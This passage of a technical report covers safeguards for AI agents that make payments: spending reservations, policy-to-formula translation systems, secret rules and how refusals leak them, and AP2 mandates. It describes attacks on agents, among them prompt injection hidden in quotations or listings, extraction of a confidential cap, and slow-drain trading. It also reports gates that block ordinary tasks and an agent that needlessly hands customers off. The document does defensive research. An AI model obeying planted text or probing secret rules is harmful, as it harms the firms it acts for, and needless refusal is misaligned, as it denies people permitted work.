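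In another ten scenarios, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction and moved the price as far as the conditions allowed. The attacker never profited, because trading fees exceeded the possible gain, but might with a larger tolerance or lower fees. Anyone can see the conditions, so an attacker can work out roughly how large a loss they allow the wallet on this trade.

All nine failures came from a slow drain, in which the agent made 20 to 30 trades that each lost about 1.8%. Each trade was within the rule, and only the session budget stopped the trading, after losses of up to $4,760. The budget also blocked some harmless transactions. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, the guard refused 17 of the 200, nine of them because of the budget.

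Ghosh also had a language model review 120 of the scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same set. Showing the model the results of the trial run did not raise its overall score and made it worse on one attack, in which the owner of a trading contract replaces its code after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions without the trial run and all five with it, because the trial run showed no problems. However, it detected that some trades had no minimum price before anyone had exploited this. A model could therefore be useful as an extra reviewer that can refuse a payment but cannot approve one that the engine has denied.

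The extra checks typically cost between $0.10 and $3.08 per transaction, depending on network fees, and each decision took about 0.16 seconds. The success rates are harder to generalise because Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence and used simplified contracts. Nobody has measured how often real transactions change between check and execution. The guard also refuses any deposit that returns nothing immediately, so it blocks genuine services for transfers between blockchains as well as fake ones.

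### Payments that pass separately and break the cap together

Some wallets can cancel a payment if the result is wrong, but bank transfers have no equivalent safeguard. The manufacturer can still keep its own figures from changing between the check and the payment. The figure most likely to change is the monthly total. Suppose the manufacturer has paid out $110,000 this month when three agents propose payments at the same moment. If the engine checks all three against that total, each one passes, and the manufacturer ends the month at $220,000, $20,000 over its cap. The engine can prevent this by setting money aside for each payment before approving it.

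| Proposed payment | Total after payment, without reservation | Total after payment, with reservation |
|---|---|---|
| $42,000 for pumps | $152,000, allow | $152,000, allow |
| $38,000 for valves | $148,000, allow | $190,000, allow |
| $30,000 for steel | $140,000, allow | $220,000, deny |

When the engine uses reservations, it allows a payment only if the money spent, the money reserved and the new amount total no more than $200,000. It must make this comparison and enter the reservation in one step, with the ledger locked. Otherwise two checks could read the old total before either has written a new one.

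In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the problem with agents that pay for language model calls. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. Without a lock, all three calls went through in each of 30 trials, costing 69 units each time. With a lock and reservations, the agents never overspent. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error arises but not how common it is. Khan also found the same pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue of reported budget problems.

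Reservations can block spending that is within budget. The cost of a call in Khan's program was not known in advance, so the program reserved 31 units for each call and let only one through, although the budget would have covered two. An invoice for $42,000 avoids this problem because its amount is known, but the final amount of a card payment may not be. In Stripe's example, a $75 authorisation settles at $92, so a reservation of $75 would be $17 short. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which traces reservations to a database method from 1986, requires the firm to reserve any margin by which the provider may exceed the limit.

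The firm also needs to know when it can release a reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents, which releases a reservation only if it is certain that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better figure is available, the system counts the full amount as spent. In the pump example, if the connection to the bank were lost, the $42,000 would still count against the cap, and the agent could not use the same money to pay the invoice again.

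Another method is to give each agent its own share of the budget and subtract that share from the total. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts. An agent could have raised its own allowance by $10,000 by giving another agent a share of minus $10,000.

If the firm relies on the card issuer to enforce its monthly limit, the spending total may be out of date. Stripe says it can take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to the total, and an agent can make many purchases in that time. Stripe can count all of one cardholder's cards together, but its total does not include the firm's bank transfers. The firm therefore needs a single ledger that covers every way its agents can pay.

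Reservations do not stop an agent from splitting a $90,000 invoice to get around the $50,000 cap, because the monthly total may have room for both halves. Uchibeke's current specification would also miss the split because it checks each call separately, but a draft of the next version adds running totals. To catch the split, the engine needs a rule that adds up all payments for the same invoice.

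## Turning a written policy into a rule a machine can decide

To stop the agent from getting around "at most $50,000 at a time" by splitting an invoice, somebody has to turn that phrase into a formula that adds up the right payments. Policy engines, smart contracts and zero-knowledge proofs all apply such formulas, not the sentence in the purchasing manual, so they depend on the translation being right. A wrong formula, like a bug in a circuit, still yields valid proofs, and the supplier can't spot the error because it never sees the rule.

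### One sentence, three formulas

The translator first lists the variables that the sentence depends on and gives each one a type. The cap needs one variable, "amount", which is a number of dollars. The formula is

allowed → amount ≤ 50,000,

or "if the payment is allowed, its amount is at most 50,000". The rule on suppliers needs a true-or-false variable, and the rule on contracts needs a start date and an end date.

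The sentence doesn't define what counts as the amount. Suppose one order of pumps costs $48,000 plus $3,840 in sales tax, and for another the supplier sends two linked invoices of $45,000 each, tax included.

| What must not exceed $50,000 | $48,000 plus $3,840 tax | Two invoices of $45,000 for one order |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment before tax | Allow | Allow both |
| Each payment including tax | Deny | Allow both |
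| All payments for one order, including tax | Deny | Allow the first, deny the second |

A solver can show that these formulas differ by finding a payment that one allows and another denies. It cannot determine which formula the firm meant, so the finance director has to choose.

Until then, the firm can enforce the strictest formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the general principle that a formula is safe to enforce if everything it allows is also allowed under the intended meaning, and safe to rely on if it holds for everything the intended meaning allows. Here the firm could enforce the cap on whole orders, while an auditor could rely on every permitted payment being at most $50,000 before tax. However, the firm may then block the $51,840 order unnecessarily. The whole-order cap is also no longer the strictest formula if an order includes a credit note, because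 a $55,000 payment and a $10,000 credit total $45,000, which is under the cap. And when the policy is in plain English, a language model judges whether a formula matches it, so the guarantee depends on the model's judgement.

### Language models as translators

When a policy is translated into a formula, the formula may fail to run, or it may run but mean the wrong thing. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) uses this distinction to measure errors. Software immediately catches a formula that doesn't run, but one with the wrong meaning can go unnoticed for months.

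*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon Web Services product that checks a chatbot's answers about a company's policy. A language model turns the policy into typed variables and rules, which a person can correct. To try to catch mistranslations, ARc has three models translate each answer into the same variables. A solver then tests whether the translations agree and whether the answer follows from the rules. If the translations differ, ARc reports the answer as ambiguous and shows a case that fits one translation but not another.

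One example is a park that charges $50, with discounts, prepaid credits and tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that she could visit for $35.34 by buying $15 worth of credits for $9.

The main test used 563 answers about 59 documents. Of these, 377 were correct, and the researchers had made most of the others wrong by removing or changing a condition. ARc judged each answer three times, using policies that no person had corrected. It wrongly approved an answer in only 10 of 1,689 decisions, for a reported soundness of 99.4%. But a system can score well on this measure by rarely approving anything. ARc gave only 179 approvals, of which about one in 18 was wrong, and it did not approve correct answers 85% of the time. When three language models read the policy and voted, they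 approved more than twice as many correct answers, and about one approval in 13 was wrong.

A payment check should do better than this, because the agent's request is already data and only the policy needs translating. Requiring three translations of the answer to agree cut the share of correct answers that ARc approved from 28.0% to 14.9%.

Correcting the policy by hand also helped. In a case study with 62 answers about Ryanair's refund policy, it raised the share of correct answers that ARc approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. About two thirds of the test answers were available during the corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. The work took several hours. One ambiguity in the policy was whether a passenger delayed by five hours could claim a refund after taking the flight. The model had also missed an exception,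 so one rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers denied boarding. ARc flagged this contradiction. Longer policies need far more review, and one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a way to check a translation without a correct answer to compare it with. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match is weaker evidence that the formula is right, because if the sentence does not mention tax, both formulas will probably leave it out.

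The same ambiguity appears in the benchmarks used to test translators. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system that translates requirements into logic about sequences of events, reports removing 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### Rules that run but block the wrong action

An agent's policy also has to fit the tools the agent uses. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate for tool calls. A person first lists conditions that software can test, such as "the user has confirmed". A language model then matches each clause of the policy to a condition and to the tools it should govern. The compiler runs this step five times and keeps the matches that a majority of the runs produce. The running gate uses no model and ignores the agent's claims about what the user approved.

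They compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under written rules. The five runs produced 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy. Most were duplicates, and the compiler ended up with 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Before merging the duplicates, it found that 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates could not work as written. One retail candidate blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. A stronger model made similar mistakes, and one of its rules would have refused every call in the airline test.

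These checks compare a rule with the list of tools, so they can't detect a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. A telecoms policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations that had ended well, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The manufacturer could likewise test its rules on last year's approved payments before enforcing them.

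To measure violations, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand. Among calls that changed something, the gate reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. In recorded runs without the gate, the compiled rules would have refused 228 airline calls and 159 retail calls. All 228 of the airline calls and 153 of the retail calls also broke the handwritten rules. Just over half of the retail violations that remained with the gate were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

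The starting figure of 66.3% depends on how the airline's policy is interpreted. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the researchers took this to mean a separate confirmation for each change. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rate without the gate is 36.8%.

A test with simulated bank customers shows how a correctly translated rule can block a valid payment. The policy, which the researchers wrote, allowed payments only to recipients whom the customer had named or already paid. Without the gate, prompt injection got the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 46.5% of trials. With the gate, the attacks never succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one of those tasks, the customer asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The gate blocked the payment because the account number appeared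 only in the file. The manufacturer would have the same problem with the first invoice from a new supplier, unless someone entered the supplier's account number separately.

### What a proof about the rules covers

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. A model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them by hand. The rules cover only the parts of τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecoms policies that software can enforce on tool calls. The paper proves that, for every possible history of calls, the program allows a call only if the formal rules permit it. The proof does not show that the rules match the English text. Two of them were stricter than the original policy, deliberately or by accident, and 164 of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped broke only those two.

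Without LEANGUARD, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, compared with none when it was in place. How the system explains a refusal affects how many tasks the agent completes. When LEANGUARD reported only that a call had not gone through, completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, completion was 70.9%, no longer a statistically significant drop.

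In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan as a short program, and a verifier checks every path through it before the agent calls any tool. If a path could break a rule, the agent receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. A monitor then checks each call as it happens, in case the agent departs from the plan or the verifier could not approve all of it.

Checking plans allows a policy to enforce rules about the order of steps and the source of values. In the airline test, the agent could cancel a booking only after a lookup showed that the customer had not yet flown on it, and the refund amount had to come from the booking record. A similar rule for the pumps would require the $42,000 to come from the invoice with the same number, so the agent could not make up an amount.

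A model drafted SOTERIA's rules, and the researchers spent a few hours per test checking them manually. They report that no agent broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks. This is expected, because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation, so the result does not show that the rules are right. The researchers found and corrected some badly translated rules while auditing the results, after their first manual check.

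| System and test | Agent's model | Rules | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 10 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | Gemma 4 26B | 5 | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| LEANGUARD with hints, three policies | Five Qwen models | 45 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| SOTERIA, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| SOTERIA, retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 53.5% | 90.4% |

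The systems can't be ranked from this table because they were tested with different models. Neither NOMOS result is statistically significant for a single attempt at each task. SOTERIA's gains probably come largely from the plan itself. Without a plan, Claude often looked up everything it needed for a retail exchange and then handed the customer to a human. Planning more than doubled the cost of an airline task, from $0.32 to $0.80. On a set of longer office and programming tasks, completion with the same model fell from 30.2% without SOTERIA to 18.6% with it, although only 11.6% of the unchecked runs finished without breaking a rule.

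A strict policy can hinder agents far more than any of these checks. In a separate test of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### Rules that need judgement

A machine can decide a rule if every term in it refers to something the firm records, such as an amount, a supplier list, a contract date or an earlier approval. "Pay a reasonable price" fails this test because the accounting system has no field for whether a price is reasonable. A broker's rule that an investment must be "suitable for the client" has the same problem.

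Sometimes the only problem is that the vocabulary lacks a term. *NeuroSTAR* found that this was the main obstacle to translating driving law. If the manufacturer has no variable for linked invoices, it can add one, but it cannot add one for "reasonable" without first deciding what the word means.

The four systems treat such rules differently. When a statement doesn't fit the policy's variables, ARc reports that it could not translate it, and the firm can pass the question to a person. NOMOS and LEANGUARD enforce only the clauses for which they have rules, so an agent can break the others without being stopped. For instance, the airline's agent must list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it, but Yu and colleagues' handwritten rules check only that the customer agreed, because software could not reliably test whether the agent had listed the details. SOTERIA can leave a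 choice within a plan to a language model and check the result against fixed conditions. For example, the model may choose which flights suit a customer, while ordinary code confirms that each flight has enough seats.

If a gate skips a clause, it can approve payments that the clause forbids. The manufacturer should therefore mark every sentence in its policy that has no formula and send the payments those sentences affect to a person. For routine purchases, it could replace "reasonable" with a measurable test, such as a price no more than 10% above the lowest of three quotes. This is a different rule, since it would block a fair price if one supplier quoted far too low and allow an inflated price if all three quoted too high.

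The firm can also record a person's judgement as data. For example, a buyer decides that $42,000 is reasonable for these pumps, and the engine checks that the approval exists. In LEANGUARD, each approval works once and for one exact action, like the grants of Wu and colleagues. In LEANGUARD's tests, a language model turned the person's words into that record, and it sometimes recorded the confirmation incorrectly. Asking the person to click a button that shows the supplier and the amount would be safer than having a model interpret a reply like "fine, go ahead".

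## Why the rules are kept private, and what allow and deny answers give away

Once the manufacturer has turned its purchasing rules into formulas, it has to decide who may read them. If it published them, the supplier could check for itself that a $42,000 payment is within the rules, and the agent would waste no time on payments that the firm will block. But other people could use the rules against the firm.

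### What outsiders could do with the rules

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard for checking agents' actions against secret rules. It gives the example of a company expense card. The card network applies its fraud rules to every purchase but shows them to neither cardholders nor merchants, because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide". A thief who knows that a bank reviews transfers above $10,000 can send $9,900 several times instead.

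A seller that knows a buyer's price cap can use it to charge more. Suppose the supplier would normally quote $42,000 for the pumps. If it knew that the agent could pay up to $50,000 without asking anyone, it might quote $49,500, and the manufacturer would pay $7,500 more for the same order. Competing suppliers limit this risk, and it hardly arises for goods at fixed prices.

A whole rulebook also shows how a firm does business. A competitor who reads the approved-supplier list learns where the manufacturer buys its parts, and may guess from a new supplier of electric motors what the manufacturer plans to build. A salesperson who knows the rule on contracts can offer 12 months to avoid a manager's review. Fatonie and colleagues warn that putting a policy on a public blockchain would leak this kind of commercial and compliance information.

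### Hiding the rules from the agent, the supplier and the public

| Who | What they could do with the rules | What they see anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Pass them on to someone who manipulates it | Which of its requests the engine allows |
| The supplier | Raise its price towards the cap | Whether the firm accepts its quotes and pays its invoices |
| The public | Evade fraud rules or study the firm's strategy | On a public blockchain, every payment that goes through |
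| An auditor | Check whether the firm followed them | The firm's records |

ERC-8354 hides the policy but not the actions the policy permits. If the manufacturer pays on a public blockchain, anyone can look up its largest payment and conclude that the cap was at least that high. Denied payments never reach the blockchain, so the public does not see them.

Sometimes the rule is known and the amount is secret. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a trading firm where one agent must confirm that a client's order is within a $10 million limit. The agent knows the limit but not the size of the order, which is $7.35 million.

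The simplest way to tell an agent about a spending cap is to write it in the prompt, but a prompt is a poor place to keep a secret. Gopalakrishna cites the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. A purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers has all three if its prompt contains the cap. A supplier could ask for the cap directly or hide the request in a quotation, much as Louck and colleagues used text in a product listing to make an agent fetch another user's payment details. An attacker can also try to override an instruction to keep the cap confidential. Even an agent that never mentions the cap may reveal it by accepting $49,000 at once and always rejecting $51,000.

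Under ERC-8354, a separate policy engine therefore applies the rules, and the agent never holds them. A manipulated agent can reveal only the answers it has received, although together these can show a good deal about the rules.

### Finding a cap in 20 answers

An answer of "allow" or "deny" gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Suppose someone can submit payments to the policy engine and knows only that the cap is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. They can always find the cap with 20 answers by testing an amount in the middle of the remaining range each time. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, which covers the million possible caps, while 19 can distinguish only 524,288.

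The search works by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. With the manufacturer's cap of $50,000, it begins like this:

| Question | Proposed payment | Answer | Remaining range for the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Deny | $0 to $499,999 |
| 2 | $250,000 | Deny | $0 to $249,999 |
| 3 | $125,000 | Deny | $0 to $124,999 |
| 4 | $62,500 | Deny | $0 to $62,499 |
| 5 | $31,250 | Allow | $31,250 to $62,499 |
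| 6 | $46,875 | Allow | $46,875 to $62,499 |
| 7 | $54,688 | Deny | $46,875 to $54,687 |
| 8 | $50,781 | Deny | $46,875 to $50,780 |
| 9 | $48,828 | Allow | $48,828 to $50,780 |

Finding the cap to the exact dollar would take up to 11 more answers, but few people would need them, since $50,000 is the obvious round figure in the range. Someone who assumes from the start that the cap is a multiple of $1,000 needs at most ten answers, because there are only 1,000 possibilities.

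The manufacturer's other rules can distort the search's result, because a plain "deny" does not show which rule the payment broke. If the manufacturer has already paid out $158,000 this month, only $42,000 of its monthly limit remains, so the search would find $42,000 instead of $50,000. A second search early the next month would find $50,000, and the difference would suggest a monthly limit.

Supplier lists take longer to extract because each question covers only one company, so testing 500 possible suppliers takes 500 questions. However, a competitor may care about only one supplier, which takes a single question to test.

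### Refusals are free, but approvals usually cost money

Only allowed payments cost money, because they normally go out. In the search above, the engine would approve three payments totalling $126,953, then a fourth, of $49,804, at the tenth question, bringing the total to $176,757. Even if the firm had paid nothing else that month, the monthly limit would now block any payment above $23,243, so the search would stall before it found the exact cap. The finance department would probably also notice four odd payments.

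Starting high avoids most of this expense. Someone who begins at $100,000 and goes down in steps of $10,000 gets five refusals and then an approval at $50,000. Nine more refusals, from $59,000 down to $51,000, show that the cap is less than $51,000. This takes 14 free refusals and one payment. Suppliers bargain similarly when they lower a quote until the buyer accepts. The approval also gives the supplier a sale at close to the highest price the agent could pay.

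An agent can also get an approval without spending money if the engine issues approvals separately from payments. Approvals under ERC-8354 expire, so an agent could request one and let it lapse. A firm that monitors for probing should therefore count unused approvals as well as refusals.

### Guessing a rule from its hash

If the manufacturer publishes a plain hash of its cap, a guesser can work out the cap without querying the policy engine. An ordinary laptop can hash every whole number below 1,000,000 in seconds and check which result matches the published hash. The manufacturer cannot limit or detect these guesses, because they all happen on the guesser's own computer.

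A complete ruleset is harder to guess, but not necessarily by much. Suppose the cap is a multiple of $1,000 below $1 million, the monthly limit is a multiple of $10,000 below $10 million, and the contract limit is between 1 and 60 months. That gives

1,000 × 1,000 × 60 = 60 million

combinations, which a computer can still try quickly. If the firm chose its approved suppliers from 30 known companies, the number of combinations rises by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. But a former employee who remembers the supplier list, and the format of the file, is back to 60 million.

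The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the firm hashes together with the rules. The number r in the earlier pump example was a salt. A guesser must find both the rules and the salt. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

ERC-8354 uses a plain hash and requires a salt only for "low-entropy" rulesets, meaning those with too few plausible versions to resist guessing. Fatonie and colleagues decided against hiding every hash with a secret key, because an auditor who received the ruleset could not then check it against the hash. But an auditor can check a salted hash if the firm provides the salt along with the rules. Salting every ruleset takes almost no extra work, and the firm does not have to judge how guessable its rules are.

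The standard also keeps the hash of every past version, so someone can try to guess an old version's rules years later. Each version needs a new salt. Otherwise, someone who legitimately received last year's rules and salt could guess this year's changes. A salt does not stop anyone from learning the cap by submitting payments to the engine.

### Timing, traffic and stated reasons

Response times can show which rule blocked a payment. The engine in Uchibeke's specification stops at the first rule a payment breaks. If such an engine checks the cap in 5 milliseconds and then needs 40 milliseconds to get the monthly total from the accounting system, a very fast refusal points to the cap. *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, a forum post by Fatonie and colleagues, lists this kind of leak as an unsolved problem. A program can apply the rules correctly and still reveal them through its outputs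 or the way it fails. Fatonie and colleagues worry most about the time needed to produce a proof, because the proof itself does not cover it.

Sending a request to a person causes a much longer delay, which anyone can notice. If the manufacturer's agent accepts a 12-month contract within a second but takes a day over a 13-month one, the supplier can guess the rule.

Traffic can reveal information even when every amount is hidden. In Gopalakrishna's system, the gateway and anyone watching the network can see who checks which rule, when and how often. A burst of checks on the order limit shows that the firm is trading heavily. He mentions but did not test three possible remedies: padding the traffic, sending checks in batches, and private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a record without revealing which one. The registry that ERC-8354 recommends also publishes the time and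 version number of each policy change, so outsiders could see, for example, that a firm changed its rules the day after a fraud.

The most direct leak is the stated reason for a refusal. If the agent proposes to pay $60,000, the wording of the reply matters a great deal:

| Reply | What the asker learns |
|---|---|
| "Not approved" | Something blocks this payment at the moment |
| "Amount too high" | A limit on the amount is below $60,000 |
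| "The limit is $50,000" | The exact cap |

ERC-8354 has one kind of approval and three kinds of refusal: a rule prohibited the action, nothing authorised it, or the engine could not evaluate the policy. ERC-8354 argues that software in charge of irreversible actions must handle these cases differently. But an answer with four possible values can carry up to two bits of information, which helps an outsider tell the rules apart. In the manufacturer's case, an excessive amount might produce the first kind of refusal and an unlisted supplier the second. A solver's counterexample, such as the price that Ghosh's guard returns as its reason, can reveal even more.

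### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to limit the number of questions. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 outcomes, so an attacker who starts with a million possible caps will typically still have about 31,000 left. An attacker with several supplier accounts could get five answers through each, so the firm should count questions per agent and in total as well as per supplier. However, the limit also lets an attacker block honest payments by using up the allowance.

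Giving the same refusal in every case hides which rule was responsible. Each answer still reveals one bit, whether the request was allowed, so 20 answers are enough to reveal the cap. Identical refusals also keep an honest agent from telling a permanent refusal from an accounting system outage, when it should try again later.

A fixed response time hides differences in how long the rules take to check. It has to be longer than the slowest check and still meet the payment deadline, which is two seconds by default when a firm reviews Stripe card purchases itself. Delaying only the refusals achieves little, because if approvals always arrive within a second, anyone can treat a longer silence as a "no" and ask the next question. To prevent this, the engine would have to reject new questions during the delay, which would also hold up honest payments.

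The firm can also send requests to a person after, say, three refusals for the same supplier. A person will easily recognise a series of invoices for $59,000, $58,000 and $57,000 as an attempt to find the limit. But reviewers are expensive, and an attacker can flood them with requests until they approve carelessly.

The manufacturer's best protection is probably to keep the engine out of the bargaining. The agent could use competing quotes to set a target price for the order, negotiate towards it, and submit only the final invoice to the engine. The supplier would then get one answer per order instead of one per quote. The target price would become the number to keep secret, but it would apply to only one order.

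### Refusals that nobody can contest

An agent can often correct a denied request if it knows why the engine denied it. In the LEANGUARD tests, however, withholding the broken rule and the hint lowered task completion by only about two percentage points, which may be acceptable when a cap needs to stay secret.

A firm can reduce this problem by explaining only errors that involve no secrets, such as a missing invoice number or an account number that does not match the invoice. The agent can fix these, and the supplier learns nothing about the cap. But an unexplained refusal then points to a secret rule.

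Giving no reason for a refusal does more harm when the refusal is wrong. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected agent cannot tell whether the engine applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule incorrectly, and they consider this an unavoidable drawback of secrecy. A refusal under ERC-8354 can at least come with proof that the engine denied this action under a particular version of the rules. The agent's operator can take that proof to an auditor, who can check the rules against their published hash.

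This only helps if the auditor can get the rules. The paper calls a firm that would show its rules to nobody "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps", and encourages firms to publish who can demand the rules, on what grounds and how quickly.

### When the refusal affects a person in the EU

If an automated refusal affects a person, European law may require an explanation even though the rules are secret. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, so it could help a customer whom a phone company's agent turns down, but not a pump company whose invoice the manufacturer rejects.

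Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

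The leading case on trade secrets is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a credit risk. The agency told her that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and said that trade secrets prevented it from telling her more. According to the Austrian court, this information suggested that she was creditworthy, the opposite of the assessment's actual result.

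In February 2025, the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to her data. The explanation must be short and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation can reveal a secret threshold. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have accepted her with €200 more income a month, she learns from one answer what would otherwise take a series of yes-or-no answers. Applicants who compare their answers can reconstruct more of the rule.

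A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

Under the ruling, a zero-knowledge proof that secret rules produced a refusal would probably not count as an explanation, because it does not show the person which of her data mattered or how. A firm that claims its rules are trade secrets must also have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, which is part of how EU law defines a trade secret. A rule in the prompt of an agent that talks to customers might not qualify.

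A company may fall under Article 22 even if someone else uses its output to make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling, which applies when a third party "draws strongly" on a credit score to decide whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a policy engine for a lender could itself be making the automated decision.

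EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon Article 22's general ban on solely automated decisions. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council text appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure.

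A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would make a narrower change, letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the draft, if several automated methods work equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive one.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing rules therefore still apply.

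The Council's position could also make it harder to use access requests to probe secret rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, such as when a person sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. The June draft notes that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. This provision might cover someone who files dozens of requests to map a bank's fraud rules, but it should not cover a customer who asks once why the bank refused her.

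## What a counterparty needs to confirm, and what signed mandates show it

The pump supplier needs to know that it can ship $42,000 worth of pumps and keep the money. The GDPR gives it no right to an explanation of the manufacturer's rules, and the supplier does not need one if its order is accepted.

### Six facts the supplier needs

The supplier can work out what to confirm by asking how the sale could go wrong later.

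| What the supplier needs to know | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Which company stands behind the agent | There is nobody to bill or sue |
| That someone approved this exact payment | The approval was for $4,200, or for another invoice |
| That the approval is recent, unused and not revoked | The agent has already used it for another order |
| That the policy engine applied the rules in force | The engine used last year's rules, or a test version with no limits |
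| That the approver had the authority | A trainee approved an order that only a director may approve |
| What recourse it has | The manufacturer disputes the charge and the supplier has no evidence |

The six facts do not include the cap because, if they all hold, the supplier is equally safe whether the cap is $42,000 or $4 million. It would need to know the cap only if the supplier itself had to check the amount against it.

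*Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026) gives a similar list of seven conditions. They include valid signatures, no revocation, and a current time that does not come from the agent's own clock. Two of the seven are not on the supplier's list. The agent must have received its operator's instructions unaltered, and when one agent delegates to another, the permission must get narrower. Hasbini's list omits recourse and the approver's position in the firm. According to Hasbini, most current designs require whoever checks such conditions to read the permission in plain text.

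If the agent only writes "approved", the supplier learns none of the six facts. A manipulated agent or a stranger posing as the manufacturer's agent can write the same word, and it does not identify an invoice, a date, a set of rules or a person. A digital signature from the agent would show which key was used to sign the message, but not that anybody at the manufacturer had agreed to the payment.

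### How AP2 carries a user's approval to the merchant

The simplest real evidence is a mandate signed by the principal. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes how Google's AP2 started in September 2025 with separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money.

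These companies include the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code. This screen must not use a language model, because AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker.

When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs a checkout document with the items and prices.
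2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed document.
3. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. It then signs both.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a substitute for the card details that is limited to this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current order.
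6. The merchant's processor checks the payment mandate and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

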